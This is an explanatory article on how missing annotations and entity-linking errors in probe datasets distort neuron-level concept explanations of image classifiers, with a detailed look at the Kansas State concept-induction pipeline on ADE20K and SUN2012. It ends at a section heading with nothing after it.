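# How errors in dataset annotation and entity linking affect explanations of neural networks

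## Explaining a network with labelled concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI that describes the inner workings of a neural network in ordinary words. Its methods produce statements such as "this neuron detects crosswalks" or "the model graded this knee as arthritic because of bone spurs". According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition of a concept is, roughly, anything that natural language can describe. This includes objects, parts of objects, colours, textures and whole scenes.

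Many methods take the words in their explanations from people who went through thousands of images and wrote down what each one contains. In some methods, a program then looks up each word in a larger reference work, such as a hierarchy of classes drawn from Wikipedia. People sometimes miss things in an image, and the program sometimes picks the wrong entry. Either mistake can later lead to a false statement about the network.

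### Activations and probe datasets

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made of many small units called neurons. For each input, a neuron produces one number, called its activation. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above a threshold the researcher chooses. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that an explanation of a neuron should give people a readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A good explanation lets a reader predict which inputs will make the neuron fire.

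To find such an explanation, researchers run the trained network on a probe dataset, a collection of inputs with annotations. An annotation is a recorded statement that an input contains a named thing. The probe dataset is usually not the data the network learned from. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, remark that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels. ADE20K, a probe dataset that recurs in this literature, contains more than 27,000 pictures of scenes in which annotators outlined and named the objects.

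We now have two facts about each image, whether the neuron fired and whether the annotation lists the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six photos, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Each candidate name for the neuron can be judged by how well it fits this pattern.

| Candidate name | Concept share | Target activation rate | Overlap |
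|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The concept share is the share of the photos firing the neuron that show the concept. The target activation rate runs the other way: of the photos that show the concept, it is the share that fire the neuron. (The paper's own terms are recall and precision.) The overlap, or intersection over union, combines the two. If $F$ is the set of photos that fire the neuron and $C$ the set that show the concept, then

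$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F \cup C|}.$$

"Animal" is too broad and "dog" is too narrow, although each has a perfect score in one column. "Pet" becomes the explanation because it is the only concept with a perfect score in all three.

The same comparison, run on thousands of street scenes instead of six animals, produces explanations such as "this neuron detects crosswalks". The result depends on the annotations as well as on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues named the neurons of one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20K as the probe dataset and once with Pascal. Neuron 465 was named "crosswalk" with ADE20K, at an overlap of 0.097, and "road" with Pascal, at 0.047. Both names could be right, since a crosswalk is part of a road, but they differ only because the probe dataset changed.

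### Methods that depend on concept labels

Those overlaps look tiny because the method counts pixels rather than whole photos. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) takes the image locations where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and measures how much they overlap with the regions that annotators outlined for each concept. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the method keeps the one with the largest overlap.

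A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of striped things, for example, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the layer's activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as "striped". They then count the zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are not stable.

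A concept bottleneck model predicts labelled concepts and bases its output on them. The x-ray model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) first predicts named findings such as bone spurs, then grades the arthritis from those predictions alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a finding and see how the grade changes. Training such a model requires concept labels for every image, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists as a costly requirement. Because the model learns from these labels, noise in them affects the model itself as well as descriptions of it.

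The remaining family of methods labels neurons using a knowledge base. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) ran 1,370 ADE20K images through a scene classifier. For each of 64 neurons, a program then searched about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for a fitting description, so a neuron's label may be one that no annotator used.

Some methods do without annotated images. Network Dissection assumes that a comprehensive set of labelled concepts exists, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call a strong assumption in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. Newer work often avoids this assumption by using another model. *LINE* (2026), for instance, names neurons using a language model and an image generator. This removes the annotator, but the labels may still have gaps. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when an evaluation generates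 its test images and uses the prompts as labels, those labels are inherently incomplete. For example, a prompt for "a kitchen" does not list a kettle that appears in the image.

### Knowledge bases and entity linking

A knowledge base is a structured collection of entries and the relations between them. For example, it might link an entry for a microwave oven to the broader class of appliances through the relation "is a kind of". Classes ordered in this way from specific to general form a class hierarchy, and whatever belongs to a class also belongs to every class above it. *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, by Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues, illustrates the benefit with a kitchen image containing a dishwasher, a refrigerator and a microwave. With the hierarchy, a program can offer the single, more general explanation that the image contains appliances.

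The annotator wrote the word "microwave", but the knowledge base may well have one entry for the oven and another for the radiation. Deciding which entry a word refers to is called entity linking. The term comes from work on text, but the task is the same when the word is an image label and the entry is a class. Dalal and colleagues link by exact spelling, so the label "door" goes to the class "door". This works for "door", but exact spelling can also match entries with different meanings. When Sarker and colleagues used it to pair entries from three knowledge bases, one of the pairs was "Sound", which is filed under bodies of water in one knowledge base and under consciousness and mind in another.

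### From annotation to explanation

In the full pipeline of Dalal and colleagues an annotation passes through six steps on its way to an explanation.

1. People annotate the images: this kitchen contains a microwave, a sink and a window.
2. A program matches each label to a class in the knowledge base.
3. The hierarchy generalises, adding every broader class. Some of these are strange. In the Wikipedia hierarchy "German inventors" sits under "Science and technology in Germany", which makes each inventor a piece of German science and technology. Sarker and colleagues put this down to the messiness of Wikipedia.
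4. A concept induction program searches for a description that holds of the images that fire the neuron strongly and not of those that leave it quiet. It ranks candidates by coverage, the share of all these images that a description sorts correctly.
5. The researchers test the best description by typing it into an image search and running the network on the pictures that come back, the target images. For neuron 1 the description was "cross_walk", and 165 of 186 target images fired the neuron, or 88.7%.
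6. They report the label as confirmed if that rate reaches 80%, no matter how often the neuron fires on other pictures.

Other methods use fewer steps. Network Dissection doesn't use a class hierarchy, but it does have a matching step that is easy to overlook. Bau and colleagues built its probe dataset by merging labels from several sources when the labels shared a synonym. Concept activation vectors can also draw on a knowledge base. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Wikidata, a structured companion to Wikipedia, to define its concepts and find examples of them.

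An error propagates along this chain because each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. Suppose the matching program links "microwave" to the radiation rather than the oven. The hierarchy then places every kitchen with a microwave under "electromagnetic radiation". The search program uses only these records, not the pictures. If the neuron fires on just those kitchens, "electromagnetic radiation" sorts every image correctly and gets full coverage.

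Whether the test catches the mistake depends partly on which class the search program happens to choose. An image search for "electromagnetic radiation" returns diagrams and antennas, which probably won't activate the neuron, so the label fails. But the program could just as easily have chosen the narrower class, "microwave". An image search for that name returns photos of ovens, which activate the neuron, and the researchers confirm a label that still points to the wrong entry.

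### Four faults that look alike

A neuron can fit a name poorly for several reasons, and we cannot tell from the score which one applies. The six photos are enough to demonstrate this. In the order given, photos 1 to 6 show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Fault | Photos that fire the neuron | Photos that count as showing the concept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing label: nobody recorded "pet" for the cat | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.67 |
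| Extra label: somebody recorded "dog" for the cat | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| Wrong match: a program linked "cat" to the brand of excavators, outside the class "pet" | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| Several meanings: the neuron responds to dogs and flamingos, and the name is "dog" | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3 | 0.67 |

Missing labels, extra labels and wrong matches are errors of the pipeline. In these cases the network is as simple as the name suggests, and correct records would bring the overlap to 1. When a neuron really does respond to several things, the records are right but the description is too short. Oikarinen and colleagues model such a neuron as "A or B", and "dog or flamingo" would indeed score 1. Researchers call the neuron polysemantic, a term easily confused with "polysemous", which describes a word with several meanings. Polysemous words are a common cause of wrong matches in the pipeline,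 while being polysemantic is a property of the network itself.

Better annotation fixes the pipeline's errors but doesn't help explain a polysemantic neuron. Giving up annotation doesn't help either. *LINE*, which works without it, lists as a limitation that it may follow only one of such a neuron's meanings.

Real cases are harder to classify than the toy ones. Dalal and colleagues' crosswalk neuron also fired on 28.9% of the pictures returned by searches for other labels. Some of those pictures show other parts of roads, which the researchers suspect triggered it, and several show bushes or plants. The neuron fired on 48% of the results for "bushes, bush". It may respond to both crosswalks and greenery, or some of the other pictures may contain crosswalks that the search term did not mention, which would make them cases of missing labels. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.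 Labels may also be missing from the original annotations. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) found ADE20K's annotations rich but too incomplete for its purposes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to separate the causes of this disagreement. Of 123 neurons that they named with both probe datasets, 69 received very different names according to their supplement (60 according to the main text). If polysemanticity caused the disagreement, each of these neurons should overlap well with both of its names. Only 7 of the 69 did, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the datasets.

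That is good evidence, but a neuron can only score on a name that the dataset uses. ADE20K labels buses "autobus", so the label "bus" scores 0.0 on ADE20K in every pair that includes it, whatever the neuron responds to. Half of the check is uninformative for those neurons because nobody had matched the two names.

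## How concept induction turns image annotations into neuron labels

The crosswalk neuron belongs to a network that researchers at Kansas State University trained to recognise scenes. Since 2023 they have published several versions of their method with full tables, so a reader can trace an annotation to a confirmed label and check what "confirmed" means.

### The network and its images

Dalal and colleagues chose ten scene categories from ADE20K. Six are kinds of room, such as bathrooms and kitchens, and four are outdoor scenes, such as streets and skyscrapers. They trained six standard image networks on these scenes, using 6,187 pictures for training and validation. They kept the most accurate, ResNet50V2, which classified 86.46% of the validation images correctly, compared with 53.57% for the second-best network.

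The network learned only from images and scene names. The researchers used the object annotations only afterwards, to label the neurons, so annotation errors can affect those labels but not the network's behavior.

They named neurons in the dense layer, the 64-neuron layer just before the output. Earlier research had found that early layers respond to lines, colours and textures, while late layers respond to things like faces and roads, which the knowledge base covers better. They recorded every neuron's activation for each of the 1,370 probe images. Fourteen neurons stayed at zero for every image, which left 50 to name.

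Each image also needs an entry in the knowledge base, because the search program works on entries rather than pixels. The researchers dropped the annotators' outlines and kept only the object names, which a function of the search program matched to classes by exact spelling. The matching did not use scene names, so a picture of a street connects to the hierarchy only through its listed objects.

### Two sets of images and a description

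In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) found the highest activation that any image produced in each neuron. Images that reached at least 80% of this maximum form the positive set $P$, and images at 20% or less form the negative set $N$. Neuron 1 peaked at 10.90, so its positive images are those at 8.72 or more and its negative images are those at 2.18 or less. Images between these values are in neither set and don't affect the label.

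Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) call the cut-offs a "best guess" in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. A pilot study tried three looser definitions, such as counting every image with an activation above zero as positive. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues reported in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) that the choice made little difference to how often most neurons fired on new images.

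Concept induction takes $P$, $N$ and a knowledge base $K$, which here holds the class hierarchy and the object list of every image. It looks for a description $E$, such as "contains a crosswalk", that meets two conditions:

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for every } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for every } n \in N.$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment, so $K \models E(p)$ means that if everything in $K$ is true, $E$ must be true of image $p$. Suppose $K$ contains the statements that kitchen A has a microwave and that every microwave is an appliance. Then $K$ entails that kitchen A has an appliance, although no annotator wrote "appliance".

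The condition on negative images, $K \not\models E(n)$, requires only that $K$ does not entail $E$ for image $n$, not that $E$ is false for that image. If an annotator overlooked a crosswalk, $K$ does not entail that the image contains one, so the image is treated as having no crosswalk.

When no description meets both conditions for every image, the program returns approximations and scores them. The score that the Kansas State group uses is coverage:

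$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

Suppose that, of five images, kitchens A, B and C strongly activate a neuron, while a bedroom and a street do not. The annotations list a microwave for A, a dishwasher for B and only a table for C. The description "microwave" sorts A, the bedroom and the street correctly, so its coverage, the share of images sorted correctly, is 3/5, or 0.6. "Appliance" also sorts B correctly and scores 0.8. If C contains a refrigerator that nobody annotated, "appliance" is true of all three kitchens and should score 1, but the program still computes 0.8.

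### How ECII ranks descriptions

An exact search is too slow for two million classes. A single run of DL-Learner, an older concept induction program, can take more than two hours, and Dalal and colleagues expected to need thousands of runs. They instead used ECII, which Sarker and Hitzler introduced in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018). ECII takes heuristic shortcuts, so it runs ten to a hundred times faster but may miss the best description.

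ECII returns a list of descriptions sorted by score, and several can tie for first place, so when Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs, they took up to five top-scoring results from each run. In the pilot study, the first 50 descriptions for neuron 5 reduced to 15 everyday words, including "table", "floor", "ceiling" and "leg". Many of the 50 were near-duplicates, such as "Floor", "WN_Floor" and "WN_Flooring", which appeared as separate classes. The "WN" prefix presumably marks names from WordNet.

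Some descriptions join two classes. One from the pilot study reads

$$\exists\, \text{imageContains}.(\text{WN\_Table} \sqcap \text{Bed}),$$

where $\sqcap$ means "and". Read strictly, this describes an image containing a single object that is both a table and a bed. Dalal and colleagues take it to mean that a table and a bed are both present. Their later labels with two parts, such as "footboard, chain", follow the same convention. In the main study the researchers kept only the description at the top of each list and called it the neuron's target label.

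For neuron 1, the top description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Since $P$ and $N$ together hold at most 1,370 images, this label misclassifies no more than eight of them. The second description was also "cross_walk", perhaps from another pair of twin classes. The third was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993. Allowing for rounding, it misclassifies at most two more images than the top description.

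Some of the strongly activating images may not show a crosswalk, and Dalal and colleagues point to two such images in their illustration. Either the records for these two images list no crosswalk, which would put them among the few images misclassified by the label, or the records list a crosswalk that is not there. It is unclear from the published material which is true.

### Testing the label on new pictures

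A high coverage score shows only that the label fits the records. To test the labels on pictures from outside ADE20K, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and downloaded the first results with a browser extension. They accepted JPEG files of at least 224 by 224 pixels. They state a limit of 200 pictures per label but report 233 for "cross_walk". For two-part labels, they searched for both words together.

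The researchers used 80% of the pictures (186 for neuron 1) to decide whether to confirm the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. Neuron 1's rate of 88.7% exceeds the 80% threshold for confirmation, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

The statistical test used the remaining 47 crosswalk pictures. Of these, 43 (91.5%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the held-out pictures for other labels. The median activation was 4.13 for the crosswalk pictures and 0.00 for the others. The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations together and measures how unlikely the order would be if the label made no difference. The test gave a z-score of −8.92 and a probability below 0.00001.

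Neuron 1 clearly responds more to the pictures Google returns for "cross_walk" than to the other pictures. The held-out pictures guard against a chance finding from the first 186, but they come from the same search and so share any fault in its results.

### Results for the 64 neurons

All 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96, but 30 failed the 80% rule. Of the 20 that passed, 19 also passed the Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level.

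| Neuron | Label | Target images that fire it | Other images that fire it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% | confirmed, fails the Mann–Whitney test |
| 1 | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% | confirmed, passes |
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 88.5% | 16.4% | confirmed, passes |
| 43 | central_reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | confirmed, passes |
| 50 | night_table | 65.6% | 62.7% | not confirmed |
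| 20 | fire_hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% | not confirmed |

The 19 successes are not equally informative. Neuron 43 passes the test easily because it responds more strongly to central reservations, the strips that divide a highway, with a median of 8.08 against 3.60 on the held-out pictures. But it also fires on 85% of the pictures that people found by searching for something else, so its firing alone is weak evidence that a picture shows a central reservation.

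Two of the confirmed neurons share the label "skyscraper", so the 20 neurons have 19 distinct labels, of which 18 pass both tests. The 2024 paper gives 19 distinct validated labels. The 2026 version gives 19 in one place and 18 in another.

Dalal and colleagues also tested the second description on each list. Fourteen of these passed the 80% rule, and all fourteen passed the Mann–Whitney test. Some belong to neurons whose first label had failed. For neuron 50, for example, the first label, "night_table", reached only 65.6%, but the second, "pillow", reached 99.4%. "Pillow" ranked second because its coverage was 0.966, compared with 0.972 for "night_table", a difference of at most nine images. If the annotations missed a few pillows in the positive images, that would be enough to produce this order, though nobody has reported checking.

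### CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 on the same network

Dalal and colleagues labeled the same neurons with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to compare the images that activate a neuron with each of 20,000 common English words. It needs no annotations. The other method uses GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The researchers gave GPT-4 the object names recorded for a neuron's positive images and for one negative image per scene category, then asked for classes of objects or scenarios that fit the positive images but not the negative ones. This method replaces ECII and the class hierarchy but still depends on the annotators' object names.

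| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Confirmed neurons that pass the Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The last figure may be one too low. For neuron 31, the table gives a z-score of −2.4 and a probability of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a probability of about 0.016, which would pass.

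Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, mainly because it produced the most distinct labels, although GPT-4 did better by number of neurons. The two methods also produce labels at different levels of detail. GPT-4 mostly named whole scenes, such as "Bathroom", "Kitchen" and "Street Scene", which is close to what the network had learned to output. For neuron 1 it proposed "Street Scene", and 92.1% of the pictures for that label activated the neuron, slightly more than for "cross_walk". The neuron also activated for 29.9% of other pictures, almost the same rate as for "cross_walk". CLIP-Dissect proposed "restaurants", and only 32.1% of the pictures for that label activated the neuron. Both "Street Scene" and "cross_walk" count as confirmed under the 80% rule, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

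People seem to prefer GPT-4's wording to ECII's. In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues showed 265 participants pairs of explanations for the difference between two groups of scenes, such as bakeries and apartment buildings. Participants preferred GPT-4's explanation to ECII's in 63% of comparisons, and a human-written explanation to ECII's in 83%. The explanations described images rather than neurons, so the experiment is evidence about how readable the labels are but didn't test whether they are true of a network.

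The argument for concept induction is that a person can follow how it derives each label from the records, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves neural networks that need explaining. Someone looking for errors can trace a wrong label to a particular record, but this tracing has to be done by a person.

### The SUN2012 replication

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, three members of the Kansas State group (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure on SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes, which has about 131,000 images. They used its ten largest categories. The best network was InceptionV3, with a validation accuracy of 92.71%. They again named 64 neurons in the dense layer using exact matches to the Wikipedia hierarchy, but retrieved at most 100 pictures per label.

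The 80% rule confirmed 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test. The three that failed were labeled "cars", "plant" and "field". There was a crosswalk neuron here too, neuron 47, which fired on 81.3% of crosswalk pictures and 23.4% of the others.

Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 for the ADE20K study, but 19 is that study's number of distinct labels. The comparable figures are 32 and 20 neurons, or 24 and 19 distinct labels. Six of the 32 neurons share the label "snowy_mountain", which nearly matches the name of one of the ten categories.

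Five of the 32 confirmed neurons fall below 80% on the held-out pictures, whereas all 20 of the ADE20K neurons stayed above 80%. Each label has about 20 held-out pictures, so a single picture changes the rate by about five percentage points, and some of this difference is probably due to chance.

The replication shows that the procedure works with another network and another set of annotators' labels. It is only partly independent evidence, because some ADE20K images come from the larger SUN database and the same group ran both studies with the same software.

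### What counts as "activating"

All these percentages depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. In the captions of their 2024 tables, Dalal and colleagues set it at 80% of the neuron's maximum. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, by the same group, reports identical figures as the percentages of images that activate the neuron above zero. For "building", both papers give 89.024% of target images and 72.328% of other images.

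The 2026 journal version contains both definitions. In one table, Dalal and colleagues report that 72.328% of other images activate neuron 0 above 80% of its maximum. In a later table, the same 72.328% is the share that activate it above zero, and only 2.276% activate it above 60% of the maximum. Any activation above 80% of the maximum is also above 60%, so the first table's caption must be wrong.

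The figures for neuron 1 lead to the same answer. In the 2023 version, Dalal and colleagues write that 43 of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures produced activations of at least 8.72, which is 80% of the neuron's maximum. If so, the median would be at least 8.72, but they report a median of 4.13.

The medians show that they did not simply use a different maximum. If "active" means above zero, the median activation for other images should be zero whenever fewer than half of them activate the neuron, and positive whenever more than half do. This holds for all 20 confirmed neurons in the ADE20K study and all 32 in the SUN2012 study, so the SUN2012 study appears to use the same definition.

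A confirmed label therefore means that at least 80% of the pictures from an image search activated the neuron, however weakly. This threshold is much lower than the captions suggest, and lower than the one used to choose the label. ECII chose "cross_walk" based on images that activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or more. At least half of the held-out crosswalk pictures activated it at less than half that value. The published tables do not show how many reached 8.72, so we cannot tell how many of the 20 labels would meet the stricter rule.

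The mistake sometimes makes the method look worse than it is. Most of the 28.9% of unrelated pictures that activated neuron 1 did so only weakly, so the label looks much better than it would if they had all driven the neuron above 80% of its maximum.

### Where the pipeline accepts a record as fact

Dalal and colleagues recommend concept induction for uses in which "provable correctness is of utmost importance". A program can prove only that a description follows from $K$. Whether $K$ is true depends on the annotators, the matching function and Wikipedia, and the later test on new pictures relies on further assumptions.

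| Step | What the pipeline assumes | For neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Every object on the list is in the picture | A recorded crosswalk is really there |
| Annotation | Every object not on the list is absent | A negative image with no recorded crosswalk has none |
| Matching | The same spelling means the same thing | The annotators' crosswalk and the class "cross_walk" are the same |
| Hierarchy | Every broader class applies | Whatever stands above "cross_walk" is also true of the picture |
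| Search for the label | The results show the concept | All 233 pictures show a crosswalk |
| Search for other labels | The results do not show the concept | No picture found with "fire_hydrant" shows a crosswalk |

Dalal and colleagues give examples of several of these assumptions failing. They used heuristics to build the hierarchy and the matches because of the scale, and they acknowledge that both contain "some imperfections". One of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 shows mostly sky, with only a sign to suggest a crossing. The procedure counts that picture against the label, although not firing may have been the correct response.

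Search results can also go wrong for a whole label. In the pilot study, a search for "edifice" returned photographs of a wristwatch sold under that name. Dalal and colleagues noticed this but kept the photographs because they had decided to use Google's results unfiltered. "Edifice" later became part of the confirmed label for neuron 63, "edifice, skyscraper". By then the search required both words, which probably excluded most of the watch photographs.

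## Objects that annotators leave out

The Kansas State pipeline treats an object as absent from an image if it is missing from the image's list of annotated objects. This assumption is more reasonable for ADE20K than for most datasets, because ADE20K's annotator tried to outline and name everything in every picture. Even so, ADE20K's lists have gaps, and most other datasets probably have more.

### One annotator and 25,000 pictures

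*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert annotated about 25,000 pictures. A fixed list of names works for a dataset restricted to 80 kinds of object, but new kinds keep turning up in pictures of ordinary rooms, so the annotator kept a dictionary and added to it along the way. It grew to 3,169 names, 476 of them for parts of objects, and by the end the annotator was still adding a new name for about every 300 objects outlined. A picture finished early cannot include names added later unless someone goes back and updates it.

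According to Zhou and colleagues, the annotator labelled objects exhaustively in every image, but labelled parts exhaustively only in the 2,000 validation images. In the other images, a door with no labelled knob may still have one. Part names do appear in neuron explanations. For example, "leg" was among the candidates for neuron 5 in the Kansas State pilot study.

To measure consistency, the researchers asked the annotator to relabel 61 randomly chosen validation images after six months. The two versions agreed on 82.4% of the pixels. Two experienced outside annotators also labelled 20 of the validation images. One disagreed with the original annotator on 58.5% of the pixels, and the other on 75%.

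| Reason for disagreement | Expert against own earlier work, mean | The same, median | Better outside annotator against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outline | 5.7% | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Different name | 6.0% | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% | 35.8% |

Most of the outside annotators' disagreement comes from objects left out. They outlined an average of 16 regions per image, while the expert outlined 29, so people annotating the same image can differ widely in how much detail they label.

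The expert's 5.9% is a share of pixels, not the share of objects missing from ADE20K. A kettle that fills a thousandth of the picture hardly affects it, although "kettle" counts as much as "wall" on a list of objects. An object that the annotator missed both times counts as agreement. The figure can also overstate how much is missing from the list, because someone who overlooks one of five chairs still lists "chair".

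Some omissions are deliberate, and having the same person annotate an image again cannot reveal them. Adela Barriuso, a co-author of the ADE20K paper and presumably its annotator, had earlier labelled more than 250,000 objects, mostly for the SUN database, which supplied some of ADE20K's images. She describes her rules in *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012). If she could not recognise or name an object, she thought it "better to pretend not to have seen" it. She never labelled reflections in a mirror, objects behind the glass doors of a cabinet, or anything behind a closed window. If a curtain hid a window completely, she labelled only the curtain.

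### Datasets made by many people

For *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset of about 108,000 images, crowd workers wrote 50 short descriptions of regions in each image, and other workers then extracted the objects from the descriptions. An object that nobody mentioned was therefore not recorded. Workers tended to begin with the most striking part of a picture. To keep the descriptions varied, software rejected any that were too similar to an earlier description of the same image or to one of the 100 most common descriptions overall, such as "sky is blue". This rule makes the most ordinary objects more likely to be left out, although "sky" can still be recorded if a worker mentions it when describing something else, such as a bird.

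The resulting gaps are easy to find. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) notes that Visual Genome may annotate only one of two chairs at a table. *DeiSAM* (2024) reports that a manual check found incomplete and erroneous records, including a test case with two missing objects and one wrong one. It adds that cleaning these up automatically would require another way to identify the objects. *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics* (2020) cites an earlier finding that, excluding counting questions, words from the annotated objects and relations could supply only 40.02% of the correct answers to Visual Genome's own questions. This figure is not a rate of missing objects, because the questions also cover other things.

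Kuznetsova and colleagues measured how often labels were missing in their own dataset, Open Images. It has 19,794 classes, too many for a person to check on every image, so image classifiers proposed labels and people confirmed or rejected them. Two experts later searched 100 images for unlabeled objects from 600 common classes. The labels covered only 43% of the classes present, or 59% excluding objects that were very small or mostly hidden. COCO's creators estimated 83% for their dataset, which has 80 classes.

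A longer checklist does not stop annotators from leaving out objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked crowd workers to tick which of a list of concepts appeared in a picture. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, and the longer list took them more than twice as long.

For each of more than 1,000 categories in *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) built two sets of images instead of checking every image. Annotators tried to outline every instance of the category in the first set and confirmed that the category was absent from the second. Up to five people checked each image for the second set, and a single report of the object was enough to exclude the image. The dataset does not specify whether the category appears in any other image.

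The records for the outlined images also include whether the outlining was complete for each pair of image and category. It was complete for 91% of pairs, and the rest often involve crowds. When annotators repeated the outlining on 5,000 images, the two rounds had an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they had marked exactly the same objects. Both rounds started from the same list of categories for each image, so the score doesn't measure whether that list was complete.

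To save work, Gupta and colleagues also outlined each category in at most 1% of the dataset's images. Most LVIS pictures of people therefore have no recorded person. LVIS images have 3.4 recorded categories on average, while ADE20K images have 10.5 object classes. Treating unrecorded objects as absent would cause more mistakes with LVIS than with ADE20K, but LVIS does include a record of which unrecorded categories can safely be treated as absent.

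The effect of a missing annotation depends on the explanation method. Concept induction, as the Kansas State group uses it, treats a room as containing a chair if at least one chair is recorded. Network Dissection compares the regions where a neuron activates with the regions annotators outlined, so every chair without an outline lowers the overlap for a neuron that responds to chairs.

### Absent or unknown

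A train timetable calls for what logicians call the closed-world reading, in which whatever is not recorded is false. If it lists no train at 3:10, there is no train. An address book calls for the open-world reading, in which whatever is not recorded is unknown, since a cousin who isn't listed may still have an address.

Knowledge bases built on formal logic normally use the open-world reading, because their contents come from many sources and nobody expects them to be complete. A reasoning program cannot conclude from "kitchen A contains a microwave" that kitchen A has no kettle. Kuznetsova and colleagues read their image labels the same way. People have verified that some classes are present and others are absent, and the presence of any other class "is unknown".

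An explanation method cannot treat every missing annotation as unknown, because it needs negative examples. If a program looked only at the images that activate a neuron, "contains a thing" would always fit them all. The program can reject a description that broad only if it also fits images that do not activate the neuron. To prefer a narrower description, the program must be able to determine that the narrower one does not fit those images.

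Under a strict open-world reading, it would have to prove this. For a description $E$, a negative image $n$ and a knowledge base $K$, the condition would be

$$K \models \neg E(n),$$

which means that $K$ entails that $E$ is false of $n$. ADE20K's object lists contain no statements of absence. The class hierarchy contains only statements that one class is a kind of another, and no absence follows from those either. No negative image could ever meet the condition, every candidate would get zero credit for all of them, and the broadest description would win again.

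Dalal and colleagues avoid this with their weaker condition, $K \not\models E(n)$, which makes the scoring closed-world while the reasoning about classes remains open-world. Network Dissection does much the same with pixels, counting every location outside the "crosswalk" outlines as something else.

Researchers who train models to recognise relations between objects face the same problem. *ReLIC-SGG* (2026) gives the example of a picture that an annotator labelled "person on skateboard". If every unrecorded relation counts as false, a model that answers "person standing on skateboard" is penalised for a correct answer. The paper proposes estimating which unrecorded relations are probably true and using only reliable negatives. *RelWitness* (2026) proposes that people sort the relations that a model predicts but annotators did not record into supported, unsupported, ambiguous and not observable.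 A list of objects cannot record the last two categories, because each object is either on the list or not.

When Kuznetsova and colleagues score an object detector on Open Images, they ignore its predictions about any class that nobody checked for in that image. This made a bigger difference than any of their other changes to the standard score. In training, a classifier with plenty of positive labels did better when the only classes treated as absent were those that had been checked and found absent than when every unverified class was.

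A neuron-labelling program could likewise score "crosswalk" only on images that someone had checked for crosswalks. But each candidate label would then have its own set of test images, which would make the scores harder to compare, and most of the two million classes in the Wikipedia hierarchy would have no checked images.

A program can use the label hierarchy to add some missing labels without anyone checking the images again. Where annotators of Open Images boxed a man only as "man", the program can add "person" because every man is a person. It cannot infer a specific label from a general one. If the only label on a car is "vehicle", to use an example from Gupta and colleagues, the annotations do not show that the vehicle is a car. A neuron that fires on cars will then seem to have fired on a picture without one.

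### A true description that seems to fail

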